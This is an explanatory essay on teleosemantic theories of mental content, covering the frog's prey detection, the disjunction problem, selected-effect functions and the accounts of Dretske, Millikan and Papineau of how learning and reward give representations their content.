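# How learning, reward and other selection processes give representations their content

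## Representation, biological function and the problem of new contents

Beliefs, memories and perceptions are about things. The belief that spring is coming is about spring, and it is true or false depending on whether spring is coming. Philosophers call such states representations, and they have long puzzled over how a physical object like a brain could contain any. Since the late 1970s, some have tried to explain this using only what the natural sciences already accept, such as causes, correlations and evolutionary histories.

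Teleosemantic theories hold that what an inner state represents depends on the biological functions of that state or of the mechanisms that make and use it, in the sense in which a heart's function is to pump blood. On the usual view, functions come from selection. Natural selection provides the textbook cases, but few people in the field think it can account for all functions, because humans think about many things that did not exist while their species evolved. Philosophers have therefore proposed that other processes can also produce functions, including learning from reward, competition among synapses and cultural transmission. Engineers now train machines by methods that resemble some of these processes. Philosophers still disagree about whether content that arises through learning differs in kind from content that arises through evolution.

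### A frog and a pellet

The field's favourite example is the frog, because of a 1959 study by Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*. They recorded the signals in single fibres of the optic nerve while magnets moved small objects around the inside of a metal dome in front of the frog's eye. One group of fibres fired when a small, dark object with a curved edge came into view, and kept firing if it stopped there. These fibres did not respond to the straight edge of a larger object or to a change in the general lighting. The frog's feeding behaviour is similarly undiscriminating. It will starve surrounded by motionless food, and it will leap at any insect-sized thing that moves like an insect, including a scrap of meat on a string.

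Suppose somebody flicks a plastic pellet past a hungry frog. Fibres in the frog's visual system fire, and the frog shoots out its tongue and catches the pellet. The physical state that triggered the strike, the pattern of firing, is the *vehicle*. What the firing is about is its *content*, which determines when the firing is correct. If the content is "food there", the firing is correct only when there is food at that spot. The pellet is not food, so the frog has *misrepresented* its surroundings. The vehicle and the content may both be exactly the same for a fly and a pellet, even though only the fly is food.

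Philosophers care more about the pellet than the fly because many of them think that a representation must be capable of error. Smoke means fire, and a certain kind of spots means measles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that this natural kind of meaning cannot be false, so if there is no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. But the sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning even when Colleen is well. Thoughts also keep their meaning when they are false, and a theory of content has to explain how brain activity goes from having only natural meaning to having meaning that can be false.

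### Why correlation is not enough

The obvious first proposal, that a state represents whatever causes it, would make misrepresentation impossible. Flies and pellets both cause the firing, so it would mean "fly or pellet", and the frog that swallowed the pellet would have been right. Anything else that set off the firing would also become part of its content. Jerry Fodor, who gave this difficulty its best-known form in 1984, called it the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the content.

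Frogs meet far more flies than pellets, but a rule that takes the content to be whatever is most probable, given the firing, still gets the wrong answer. Suppose that flies cause 95 of every hundred firings and pellets cause 5. Given a firing, the probability of a fly is 0.95, while the probability of a fly or a pellet is 1. The rule therefore selects "fly or pellet" as the content, and it will select the disjunction whenever the second cause sometimes operates.

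The reverse rule, that the content is whatever makes the firing most probable, does better. If flies trigger the firing nine times in ten and pellets only six times in ten, the rule favours "fly" over "fly or pellet". But a fly makes the firing probable only by producing an image on the frog's retina, so the image makes the firing at least as probable as the fly does, and normally more probable. The rule therefore cannot select the fly over the retinal image. This is the distality problem, since the content of a perception usually lies out in the world rather than at a nearer link in the causal chain.

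Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, examined eight theories of this purely probabilistic kind and 240 hybrids of them. Some could solve the disjunction problem and some the distality problem, but none could solve both. Their result covers only theories that use nothing besides causes and probabilities, and they don't rule out a solution, but a more sophisticated correlation now seems rather unlikely to solve both problems.

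Another repair counts only the causes that operate in normal conditions. On this view, a fox in fog may trigger a thought of a dog, but in good light at close range only dogs do. Fodor objected that this leaves open whether the thought means "dog" or "dog in good light", and why it should still mean "dog" in fog. The frog raises a further problem, because the pellet fools it in broad daylight from a few inches away. Pellets seem to be abnormal because snapping at them is not what the mechanism is *for*, rather than because of the viewing conditions.

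### What a heart is for

That thought needs a theory of what things are for, and the standard example is the heart. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise with every beat, so we can't distinguish the two effects by correlation. Yet pumping is the heart's function, and the noise is a by-product. The selected-effects theory explains the difference by history. A trait's *selected-effect function* is the past effect that explains why selection favoured the trait. Hearts exist today partly because pumping blood, unlike making noise, helped earlier animals survive and reproduce.

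The philosopher Karen Neander gave a much-cited statement of the theory in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991). Neander defines an organ's function as what earlier organs of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (roughly, their success in leaving offspring and helping relatives to do so) and thereby caused natural selection to favour the genes for that type of organ.

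Justin Garson, another philosopher who defends a theory of this type, points out that it solves an old puzzle about how a trait's effect can explain why the trait exists, without the effect having to come before its cause. Biologists say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. On this theory, zebras have stripes today because stripes deterred flies in the past and striped zebras outbred plain ones.

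The theory also allows for malfunction, the feature that matters most for representation. A heart gets its function from its history, so a heart in cardiac arrest still has the function of pumping even though its present condition prevents it from doing so. This is why doctors can call its state a failure and not merely a change. Garson calls functions "normative" only in the sense that things can fail to perform them, which implies no moral or practical "ought".

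Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that a thing's function is any result of its being there that also explains why it is there. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, he later conceded a counterexample. A man grips an electrified pole, and the current running through him stops him from letting go. His grip lets the current through, and the current explains why the grip is still there, but nobody would say that the grip has the function of conducting electricity. Since feedback alone is not enough for a function, many later theorists have required a history of selection. Some require recent selection, because penguins' flippers no longer have the function of flight, though they descend from limbs that did.

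### The teleosemantic idea

Teleosemantics applies this distinction between function and failure to representations. Mechanisms in the frog produce the firing, and another mechanism, the *consumer*, uses it to aim the tongue. Ancestral frogs benefited from this arrangement when the firing coincided with food, and those occasions explain why frogs still have it. So the firing has the content "food there", and when a pellet triggers it, it misrepresents, much as the heart in cardiac arrest malfunctions. Pellets are not part of the content, however reliably they trigger the firing, because swallowing plastic never helped frogs leave more descendants. The standard of correctness comes from what the system did on the occasions that explain why it exists, and a representation's present causes, or even its most frequent ones, need not meet that standard.

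Teleological theories differ on what a frog represents when it sees prey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) contrasts Ruth Millikan's theory, on which the content is "frog food", with Neander's, on which it is closer to "small, dark, moving thing". Neander argues that selection cannot have favoured sensitivity to nutritional value, because no frog's eye has had it. On her view, a frog that snaps at a small, dark, moving pellet makes no error, though a brain-damaged frog that snaps at the experimenter's hand would. Both sides agree that functions make misrepresentation possible, but they disagree about which function determines the content.

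### Traffic lights and protons

Frogs evolved alongside flies, but traffic lights are a recent invention. A driver who sees a red light and brakes is in an inner state about the light, and such a state can be wrong, as when the driver mistakes a red shop sign for a traffic light. Yet none of the driver's ancestors benefited from detecting traffic lights, so natural selection cannot have favoured any state for doing so.

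Protons raise the same difficulty for a different reason. They existed long before animals did, but they are everywhere, so an ancestor could hardly have benefited from responding to protons in one place rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about quarks, and gives thoughts about the future and about things that do not exist as further examples. *Novel contents* are about things that played no such selective role in the evolution of the species. Christopher Peacocke argued in 1992 that teleological theories face a special problem with contents that could not have affected fitness. The theories might explain contents about food, shelter and mates, yet be unable in principle to explain these others. However, no rival naturalistic theory has yet given a clear account of how people think about carburettors or democracy either.

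One answer is that new thoughts are new combinations of old concepts, though this only helps if the old concepts suffice. Fred Dretske proposed that learning can give an inner state a new function during the animal's life. Millikan held that an evolved learning mechanism passes a derived function on to what it produces, even if the product is new. David Papineau treated individual learning as a selection process alongside evolution. Culture might also select, by preserving some words and practices and letting others die out. Garson holds that neural structures can gain functions by outlasting others because of what they do, without any copying. Nicholas Shea adds that an effect may count as a function because it has helped the individual organism survive. A minority would define a part's function by what it contributes to the organism now, regardless of its history.

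### Learning from signals and learning from consequences

Several of these answers rely on learning, and psychologists have long distinguished two basic forms of it. In *classical conditioning* an animal learns that one stimulus predicts another, whatever the animal itself does. Pavlov (1927), in *Conditioned Reflexes*, described a dog that had learned to treat the ticking of a metronome, a sound that played no part in the evolution of dogs, as a signal for food. Surgery had moved the opening of a salivary duct to the outside of the dog's skin, so that an observer could count the drops. With no food in sight, saliva began to flow nine seconds after the metronome started, and eleven drops came within 45 seconds. The dog also turned towards the place where its food usually arrived and licked its lips. Even the sight of meat is a learned signal, since puppies that had lived on milk alone did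 not salivate at it until they had eaten meat several times.

In *operant conditioning*, a behaviour becomes more or less frequent because of its consequences. Edward Thorndike's experiments with cats are the classic example, although the term came later. A cat is put in a box whose door opens when the cat turns a button. It claws and pushes at various things, happens to turn the button, and gets out and is fed. Over repeated trials, it comes to turn the button promptly. Timing matters a great deal. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) expected a cat to learn fastest if the door opened one second after the turn, and almost certainly never to learn if it opened after 500 seconds.

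Thorndike generalised from such cases to the *law of effect*. When satisfaction closely follows an animal's response to a situation, the response becomes more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur. Discomfort weakens the connection, and the greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change. Thorndike defined a satisfying state of affairs by behaviour, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve. This matters for anyone who wants to explain mental content by way of learning, because the explanation would fail if "satisfaction" already presupposed a mind.

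Thorndike already described the successful response as the one that "is selected" from those the animal has available. He also saw that this selection need not favour what natural selection favours. Food satisfies a hungry animal and keeps it alive, but overeating and drunkenness also satisfy people, without helping them reproduce. So if learning does create functions, they may differ from the functions that evolution creates, even though the capacity to learn evolved.

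The behaviourist B. F. Skinner turned the comparison between learning and natural selection into a general thesis. *Selection by consequences* (Skinner 1984, first published in 1981) describes operant conditioning as "a second kind of selection by consequences", with natural selection as the first and the evolution of cultures as the third. On Skinner's account, inherited behaviour works well only in conditions like those that selected it. Conditioning lets an animal acquire behaviour to suit a new environment, because events that follow a new response can strengthen it immediately. Novel contents seem to require this flexibility. However, Skinner was explaining behaviour and had no use for inner representations, so we need a further argument to get from the selection of a movement to the content of the state that causes it.

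### Three terms from machine learning

Skinner allowed that selection by consequences might also occur in machines made by living things. Three terms are enough to follow most of the later debate about machines.

In *supervised learning*, engineers give a system examples together with the right answers, such as photographs labelled "traffic light" or "no traffic light". Training adjusts the system so that its answers come closer to the ones supplied.

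In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward that depends on their results. Training makes actions that bring more reward more likely, without anyone having to specify the right action in advance.

*Gradient descent* is a common way of making such adjustments in a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers. It calculates whether raising or lowering each number would reduce the error, shifts each one slightly in that direction, and repeats this many times.

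*Spike-Based Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Space* traces reinforcement learning back at least to the law of effect, which Thorndike drew from his experiments with cats. Gradient descent fits the pattern of selection less well, because in its basic form it alters a single network step by step, with no population of competing networks from which the better ones survive.

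## Dretske: indicators put to use by reward, 1981–1993

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin, tried to explain belief in terms of information, which thermometers and tree rings also carry. He used "information" in a strict sense adapted from the mathematical theory of communication. A reading on a fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the probability of petrol is 1 given the reading and less than 1 without it.

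Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, explained why a signal must give a condition a probability of 1 to carry the information that the condition holds. If 0.9 were enough, a brain signal might make a certain retinal image 0.91 probable, and the image might make a bird 0.91 probable, while the probability of a bird given the brain signal fell below 0.9. The information about the bird could then be lost even though every link in the chain met the threshold. The requirement of 1 is easier to meet than it sounds, because Dretske calculated the probabilities against fixed background conditions. The bare possibility that a gauge's spring might start to behave like putty doesn't stop the gauge from carrying information.

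Information in this sense, like the natural meaning of smoke, cannot be false. Dretske therefore turned to learning to explain how beliefs can be false.

### The learning period

A patch of blue ink on a map means that there is water at a certain place, even if the map-maker put it there by mistake, because map-makers use blue ink to carry that information. Nobody assigns such functions to neurons, but Dretske thought that neural structures acquire them when somebody learns a concept. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, with some kind of feedback, until a structure in the child's head responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the child has a false belief, because the aeroplane has triggered a structure that developed to carry information about birds.

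Everything a child learns to call water also contains oxygen atoms, so one might ask why the child has not acquired the concept of oxygen instead. Dretske's answer was to test the child on rust or air, which also contain oxygen. If the child doesn't call them water, then the child had not become sensitive to oxygen.

Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, called Dretske's appeal to a learning period "ingenious but hopeless". He objected that there is no moment at which our use of a symbol stops being practice and starts being in earnest. He also objected that the proposal allows only learned states to misrepresent, so innate information could never be false. Dretske could perhaps have accepted a blurred boundary between practice and earnest use, but these objections were preliminary to Fodor's main one, which is harder for him to accept.

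Suppose that only birds trigger the structure in the child's head during training, and that an aeroplane triggers it the day after. An aeroplane would also have triggered it during training if one had flown over. Information in Dretske's sense depends on what would trigger the structure as well as on what does, so even during training the structure carried only the information "bird or aeroplane". The child who says "bird" at an aeroplane is therefore right, and the account still faces the disjunction problem. Dretske could not easily dismiss causes that never occurred, because he had relied on them himself. He held that if a planet has both water and a different liquid that passes for water, someone there who has learned the concept from only one of them still has a concept that covers both.

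The natural reply is that the teacher would have corrected the child. Fodor agreed that this separates birds from aeroplanes, but said it does so only by making content depend on what the teacher intends to reward. An intention already has content, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

### Triggering causes and structuring causes

In his next book, *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske gives an account that does not require a teacher. He starts from a puzzle about explanation. Fred walks into the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes he can get one there. A physiologist could explain the same walk in terms of muscle contractions and nerve impulses, without mentioning drinks. If the physiological explanation is complete, it is unclear what is left for the content of Fred's belief to explain.

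Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, set out Dretske's solution in detail, starting with his claim about what behaviour is. If an experimenter lifts a rat's paw, the paw moves, but the rat hasn't done anything. When the rat presses a lever, something inside the rat produces the movement. Dretske therefore identified behaviour with the whole process in which an internal state, C, causes a movement, M. One can ask what triggered the process on this occasion, and also why C causes M rather than some other movement or none.

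Suppose a friend's garage door opens on a warm day because the heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, closing a circuit that powers the door's motor. The rise in temperature is the *triggering cause*. The *structuring cause* is whatever led someone to connect the thermostat to the door, perhaps your friend's wish to cool the house or to let the dog out in hot weather. In a later paper, *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske drew the same distinction using a computer. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and the programming are the structuring causes. He hoped to leave triggering causes to biology and find a place for content among the structuring causes, so that biological and psychological explanations would not compete.

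For Dretske, C *indicates* a condition F if C reliably correlates with F. Ludwig (1993) reports in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* that Dretske later made it clear he still meant a probability of 1, given fixed background conditions. A state usually indicates many things. For example, an unusually wide fifth ring in a tree trunk may indicate both that the tree grew vigorously in its fifth year and that the year was wet. A *representation* is an indicator that has the function of indicating a particular one of these conditions. The strip in a thermostat has the function of indicating temperature because an engineer wired it in to do so. In an animal, reward rather than an engineer can connect the indicator to behavior.

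### A bird learns to eat red pellets

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) illustrates the theory with a bird. At the start, the bird's visual system enters a state, C, when a red pellet is in view. C indicates red pellets but has no particular connection with pecking. The bird explores, pecking at various things, and sometimes pecks at a red pellet, which turns out to be good to eat. The reward strengthens the connection between C and pecking. It does not do the same for states that indicate other things, because pecking while they are active does not reliably bring food. Eventually, when the bird sees a red pellet, C triggers a peck.

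Dretske called this step *recruitment*. Learning has given C control of a movement because C indicates red pellets. C thereby acquires the function of indicating red pellets, and so represents them. It also counts as a belief, or at least a primitive forerunner of one, since Dretske thought of beliefs as internal maps by which an animal steers.

Now suppose somebody scatters red glass beads on the ground. A bead triggers C, and the bird pecks at it. Beads played no part in how C came to control pecking, so C has misrepresented the bead as a pellet.

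Fodor would point out that a bead would have triggered C during the learning period too. Reward partly answers this objection, because a peck at a bead would have brought no food, whatever anybody intended. But if beads could always trigger C, then C indicated pellets only in surroundings without beads, and Dretske has to count the absence of beads among the fixed background conditions. *Naturalizing Semantics*, a study of Fodor and Dretske, concludes more harshly that Dretske's appeal to learning doesn't establish that misrepresentation is possible at all.

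The theory also relies on assumptions about brains, which Lockery and Stich checked against the neuroscience of the time. Little was known about the mechanism of operant conditioning, so they turned to classical conditioning in the sea slug *Aplysia*. The slug withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout, and more than 20 sensory neurons respond to touch there. When experimenters paired the activity of one of these neurons with a shock to the tail, the gill afterwards responded more strongly to that neuron, but not to an unpaired one. The change took place at the synapse between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron. This is very close to Dretske's picture, in which learning selects one indicator from several and gives it more control over a movement. The conditioning only strengthened an existing connection, but the theory doesn't require learning to create new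 ones.

Reward also determines what the bird wants. According to Ludwig's summary, Dretske identified a pure desire for a result R with a tendency to connect an indicator with a movement when the movement, made while the indicator is active, leads to R. If getting food strengthens the link between C and pecking, the bird desires food. On a day when food would not strengthen any such link, the bird has no such desire. Like Thorndike's definition of satisfaction, this one avoids presupposing a mind, since it mentions only R's effect on the animal.

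Belief and desire can now together explain the pecking. C causes pecking because C indicated red pellets and pecking at them brought food. In ordinary terms, the bird pecks because it thinks there is a pellet in front of it and wants to eat.

### Why evolution was not enough

The frog that snaps at flies seems to have much the same arrangement as the bird, except that natural selection, not reward, produced the wiring. Dretske argued that evolution doesn't make what an internal state indicates a cause of the individual's behaviour, though he did not deny that evolution can give an indicator a function.

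An individual frog strikes because it inherited genes that produce this wiring. Selection explains why such genes are common among frogs, but the frog would have the same wiring even if it had grown up in a laboratory where nothing moved except plastic pellets. What the firing indicates in this frog's own life has not affected how it behaves. In the bird's case, what the firing indicates has shaped its behaviour. If the red pellets had been bitter, the same bird with the same genes would not now peck at them. Lockery and Stich, who criticised much of the theory, accepted that explanations need this sort of history. A complete account of the circuitry doesn't explain why one rat presses a lever when a light comes on and its identical twin does not.

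Dretske therefore holds, with a qualification, that learned content differs in kind from evolved content. In both cases, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. But the fact that the state indicated F helps explain why this individual acts as it does only when the function comes from learning.

Dennett (1991), in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*, asked why evolution or a designer could not do what learning does. Either can make an internal state produce suitable behaviour in suitable conditions, and the resulting circuit might be identical to one that learning produced.

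Butlin considers two replies. The first is that without the learning requirement, plants and simple gadgets would qualify as agents whose behaviour is governed by thought. A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with low temperatures and turns on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant Dretske discussed, changes the colour of its flowers at the height of summer, so it must contain some state that correlates with the season. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying, and it seems to rely on our reluctance to credit plants with thoughts, which we could justify in other ways. The second reply is that an agent needs some independence from the information that went into its original construction. Learning provides this independence, but Butlin thinks a full justification of the learning requirement would take more argument.

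Dretske's own argument is better than either reply, though it may establish less than he wanted. If somebody replaces all the pellets with beads overnight, the bird will still peck in the morning, just as the laboratory frog will snap at plastic. Unlike the frog, the bird will probably give up after enough beads. But on that first morning a past correlation explains the behaviour of both animals, and the only difference is that the bird's lies in its own past and the frog's in its ancestors'. This difference matters if explaining an action means giving the individual's own reasons, as Dretske believed. Anyone who thinks that an instinct or a robot's good design could also supply reasons will want to know why the individual's past is special. Dretske was committed enough to requiring an individual history that he concluded in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible.

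### Reward and reliability

In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) examined the two halves of the theory, reliable correlation and biological function. He concluded that Dretske's attempt to "marry" them fails, although parts of the failure point towards a better theory.

Reward can give C control of pecking even when C does not indicate pellets. If three in every ten of the red things the bird meets during learning are beads, pecking at red things is still rewarded often enough for the bird to learn to do it. But the probability of a pellet, given C, is then 0.7, so C does not indicate pellets and cannot have gained control of pecking by indicating them. Dretske could say that C represents "pellet or bead", but then the bird never makes a mistake about beads. If he instead relaxes the demand for a perfect correlation, C is recruited because pecking in response to it is rewarded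 often enough, and a state can be useful in this way without being a reliable sign of anything that matters to the bird.

Operant conditioning raises another difficulty, which critics have blamed on Dretske's failure to define "function". Lockery and Stich describe a rat that gets food for pressing a lever when a light is on, but only some of the time. If the rat's internal state represents whatever explains the learning, it seems to represent only the flashes of light that went with food. Yet the rat also presses during the other flashes, and it can't tell the two kinds apart. It is more natural to take the state to represent the light. But if we count every flash because the rat can't tell them apart, we seem to have to count everything else that triggers the state, which again makes misrepresentation impossible. One suggested repair defines the function by the changes that learning makes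 in the brain. Behaviour is then explained by the conditions that accompanied the activity of a neural circuit, sometimes picked out by the animal's goals, and by the movement that the circuit triggers, so talk of representation may add rather little to the explanation.

In *Building Belief*, a contribution to a symposium on Dretske's book, Stich (1990) raised a similar doubt using the example of butterflies. Monarch butterflies taste foul, and a bird that eats one soon learns to avoid them. Viceroys are harmless but look much the same. The internal state that makes the bird avoid these butterflies indicates monarchs where there are no viceroys, but only "monarch or viceroy" where viceroys are plentiful. Stich imagined a species of bird living across an American state where viceroys are plentiful at one end and gradually decline to none at the other. No principle determines where along the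 way the birds' internal state begins to indicate monarchs alone, so we cannot say whether a bird in the middle makes a mistake when it avoids a rare viceroy.

Dretske could perhaps have accepted that this distinction is vague, as many useful ones are. Stich's other example is more troubling because nothing in it is a matter of degree. An experimenter closes a switch, which turns on a light in a rat's box and closes a second switch that connects the bar to the food supply. After training, the rat has an internal state that makes it press the bar. The state indicates that the light is on, that the second switch is closed, and that pressing the bar will produce food. Stich found nothing in the ordinary notion of a function that settles which of these the state has the function of indicating. One defence of Dretske is that a general analysis of functions would remove the vagueness. Dretske had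 already tackled a version of the problem in 1986.

### Whether content does any work

Ludwig objected that even if the bird's state C has a definite content, it may acquire that content too late to explain anything. C acquires the function of indicating red pellets only when learning has connected it to pecking, and by then it already causes pecking. So having that function cannot be why C causes pecking. C causes pecking because it indicated red pellets earlier, before it represented anything.

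In a 1991 discussion with Ludwig, Dretske replied that a belief's content is still relevant because it points to the past facts that provide the explanation. Ludwig wondered why we shouldn't then just cite those facts. Dretske's reply does explain why mentioning beliefs is a useful shorthand for a long history. But he had set out to show how reasons can be causes, and if his reply is right, a belief's content isn't a cause.

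Hofmann and Schulte (2014) argued in *The structuring causes of behavior* that even past indication is not the cause. Indication is a general relation between types of states, whereas learning responds to particular events. The bird's connection grew stronger because C was active on a series of occasions when a pellet was there. If the two had coincided on those occasions by luck, the bird would still have learned to peck.

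Ludwig also thought that Dretske had misunderstood what people want when they ask for someone's reasons. His example was a person who came into existence five minutes ago and has just opened a window. We would readily say that this person wanted fresh air and thought that opening the window would help. Dretske's view rules this out, because the person has no history of learning. Ludwig admitted that a defender of Dretske could reject the example as begging the question, and he did not rest his case on it.

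Human beliefs raise a further problem because they don't lead to any one kind of movement. Someone who believes that you have insulted them may say nothing, insult you back, hit you, or plan your downfall. The bird's state, by contrast, gained control of a single movement, and the state's history explains that movement. Ludwig considered a revised theory, in which learning gives a state a role that depends on the animal's other beliefs and desires, but he doubted that simple reinforcement could produce such a role. In *How Reasons Explain Behaviour*, a reply to two other critics, Dretske (1996) conceded that he had not extended his account to novel behaviour but denied that it could not be extended. He said that a chapter of the 1988 book was on this subject.

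Lockery and Stich concluded that Dretske's notion of representation might suit rats and sea slugs but was too coarse for people. For example, Fred may believe that the stone in his wife's ring is a diamond without knowing how to tell a diamond from a fake. None of his states indicates diamonds, so there has been no diamond indicator for learning by reward to put to use.

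## Millikan and Papineau: direct and derived functions, 1984–1993

Dretske held that through learning, but not through evolution, what a state indicates becomes a cause of what the individual does. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, who both published teleological theories of content in 1984, did not make this distinction between learned and evolved states. On both theories, a learned belief has a function in the same sense as a heart does, and its content depends on that function. They disagreed about where the function comes from. Millikan's main answer was that a learned state derives its function from the evolved mechanism that produces it. Papineau thought learning is itself a process of selection, so a learned state can have a function in its own right.

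### Copies and their functions

Millikan set out her theory in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). She wanted one notion of function that would apply to organs, tools, words, customs and inner representations, and she called it *proper function*. Some readers misunderstood the name. In *Biofunctions* (2002), Millikan explained that "proper" here means "one's own", like the Latin *proprius*, and that she had never meant to analyse how biologists use the word "function".

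Millikan's definitions begin with copying. A *reproductively established family* is a set of things that resemble each other because they descend by copying from the same model. Something counts as a copy only if it would have been different had its model been different. Genes form such families. Millikan counts hearts as a higher-order family because copied genes build them, even though no heart is itself a copy of a parent's heart.

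A member of a family of copied items has a *direct proper function* if its ancestors had an effect that helps explain why the copying continued. This condition alone would also give functions to the stages of any cycle, since each round of evaporation in the water cycle helps bring about the next. Millikan therefore adds that the family must have survived because its distinctive trait correlated with the effect, while rivals without the trait did worse. Because function depends on this history, a heart in cardiac arrest, a deaf ear and a word mispronounced beyond recognition all keep their functions.

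This is a selected-effects theory in very general terms, and it does not yet explain the traffic-light case, because a driver's newly learned state has no ancestors. Millikan's solution depends on *relational functions*. An item has a relational function if its job is to produce something that stands in a certain relation to something else. An adding machine may show 237 on one occasion and 257,000 on the next, but it does the same job both times, showing the sum of the numbers it receives.

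Millikan thinks we should describe functions in the most general terms that still explain how the item works. Fruit flies that live under heat stress for many generations develop thicker skins, which would keep out cold in the same way as heat. She therefore says that the thick skin's function is to insulate the fly, even though only heat threatened its ancestors.

### A chameleon on a blue tarpaulin

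Millikan's own example is a chameleon, assumed to change colour for camouflage. The mechanism that rearranges the pigments in its skin has the relational function of making the skin match whatever the animal is sitting on. Roloff points out in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that real chameleons may change colour partly or wholly to signal to each other.

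Suppose a chameleon climbs onto a bright blue tarpaulin and turns blue. None of its ancestors ever sat on that colour or turned blue, so selection cannot have favoured blue skin. But the chameleon's colour-changing mechanism has the function of matching the skin to the background, so while the background is blue, it has the function of turning the skin blue. Millikan calls this second function an *adapted function* and the tarpaulin the *adaptor*. The mechanism loses the adapted function when the chameleon leaves the tarpaulin. "Adapted" here does not refer to Darwinian adaptation.

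The blue skin also has a function, which is to hide the chameleon, although the colour is new and no process of selection has ever acted on it. The mechanism changes the skin's colour, which makes the animal hard to see and so keeps predators from eating it. Whatever the mechanism has the function of achieving by way of the blue skin is a *derived function* of the blue skin. Roloff stresses that a product inherits only the functions that come later in the same chain, so the blue skin would not inherit any unrelated job the pigment mechanism also did.

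If the chameleon sits on the blue tarpaulin and turns green, the mechanism has failed to perform its adapted function of making the skin blue. Millikan holds that the green skin still has the derived function of hiding the chameleon, though it fails to perform it. In her account, a colour can be malformed, just as a heart can, and it keeps its derived functions as long as the way it came about approximates, "in some undefined degree", to the way such colours normally come about. A splash of green paint on the animal's back would not have this function, because it came about too differently.

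The mechanism may fail because it is broken or because it is operating in the wrong conditions, perhaps under a strange light. Similarly, a working coffee machine makes no coffee if somebody has forgotten to fill it. Roloff explains why Millikan had to allow for both kinds of failure. Belief-forming mechanisms have the function of producing true beliefs. If their products had functions only when everything had gone normally, a false belief would have no function, and therefore no content that could be false.

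### From bee dances to learned beliefs

According to Millikan, a honeybee's dance represents something because other bees use it, whereas the blue skin has a function but doesn't represent anything. The angle of the dance corresponds to the direction of nectar relative to the sun, and a mechanism in the watching bees, called the consumer, turns the angle into a direction of flight. The consumer leads the bees to nectar only if there is nectar in the direction that corresponds to the dance, and that condition is the dance's content. The dance has the derived function of sending the other bees in that direction, even if no bee in the lineage has danced at this angle before.

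A mistaken bee dance can have a derived function that conflicts with its content. Suppose a bee has found nectar in the south-west but performs the dance for south-east. The dance derives one function from the mechanism that produced it, which had the job of sending the other bees south-west. As a member of the family of bee dances, it also has the function of sending bees in the direction that corresponds to its angle, here south-east. Its content follows the angle, because the watching bees rely on that, so the dance is false. If the content followed the place where the dancer found nectar, no dance could be wrong.

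Millikan treats learning in the same way. A young sea otter learns from its mother what to eat. Millikan describes the learning mechanism as having the relational function of disposing the pup to eat whatever its mother eats. If the mother eats sea urchins, the pup acquires a state with the derived function of making it collect and eat sea urchins. A pup whose mother eats abalones acquires a state with a different derived function through the same mechanism. The mechanism's function is not specific to urchins, and the presence of urchins alone would not give any state in the pup a function, so the new state's function depends on both. If a mother began eating a food that no otter had eaten before, her pup would acquire a state for that food without any change in its genes.

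The otter's state is more like an appetite than a belief. Pavlov's dog, which salivated at the ticking of a metronome, had a state closer to a belief. Suppose that classical conditioning evolved because it lets animals register whatever regularities hold in their surroundings. Its rule might be that when one stimulus regularly comes before another, the brain should form a state that the earlier stimulus triggers and that prepares the animal for the later one. In Pavlov's laboratory food followed the ticking, so the dog's new state had the function of preparing it for food, and represented that food was coming. If the metronome ticked and no food arrived, the state was false. Had a shock always followed the ticking, the same rule would have produced a state that represented a coming shock, perhaps in some of the same neurons.

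Mechanisms of this kind can also produce further mechanisms. Evolution might supply a mechanism for forming concepts, and a concept might have the function of helping to form beliefs. Roloff uses democracy as an example. Suppose people have a mechanism whose function is to form a concept of whatever they have just come across, so that they can collect and store information about it. When somebody first hears about democracy, the mechanism produces a concept with the derived function of storing information about democracy, and it would produce one for traffic lights in the same way.

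On Millikan's view, learned contents can be entirely new, but they are not a new kind of content. She describes derived functions as "fragments torn from the same old relational functions operating in new contexts". Dretske required an individual history of learning for a state's content to explain behaviour. Millikan was explaining what gives a state its content, which on her account takes only a mechanism with the right past and a particular set of circumstances.

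### Papineau: learning as selection

In *Representation and Explanation* (1984), Papineau argued that an account of how mental states cause each other and cause behaviour leaves out what those states are about. He used their biological purposes to explain what they are about. Like other selected-effects theories, Papineau's *Philosophical Naturalism* (1993) defines a thing's purpose by its history, as whatever effect led some process of selection to favour things of its kind.

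This definition does not limit selection to genes. Papineau thought that individual learning, at least in its early stages, must involve an innate tendency to strengthen neural pathways that lead to certain results and weaken those that lead to others. The pathways available in a particular brain depend on accidents, including knocks on the head, and he compared these accidents to mutations. A state that learning keeps because of what it does has a purpose in the full sense, although it is not innate. In Millikan's terms, its function is direct rather than derived.

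Papineau's example, from a 1987 book, is a child learning to say "blue". As Kingsbury (2008) retells it in *Learning and Selection*, adults encourage the child when a belief leads it to say something like "blue" while pointing at a blue thing. The tendency to form that belief in front of blue things becomes fixed, and the tendency to form beliefs that would lead the child to call them "red" dies out. The belief therefore has the function of being present when there is something blue. Kingsbury doubts that children learn colours or colour words this way, but the example shows what Papineau had in mind.

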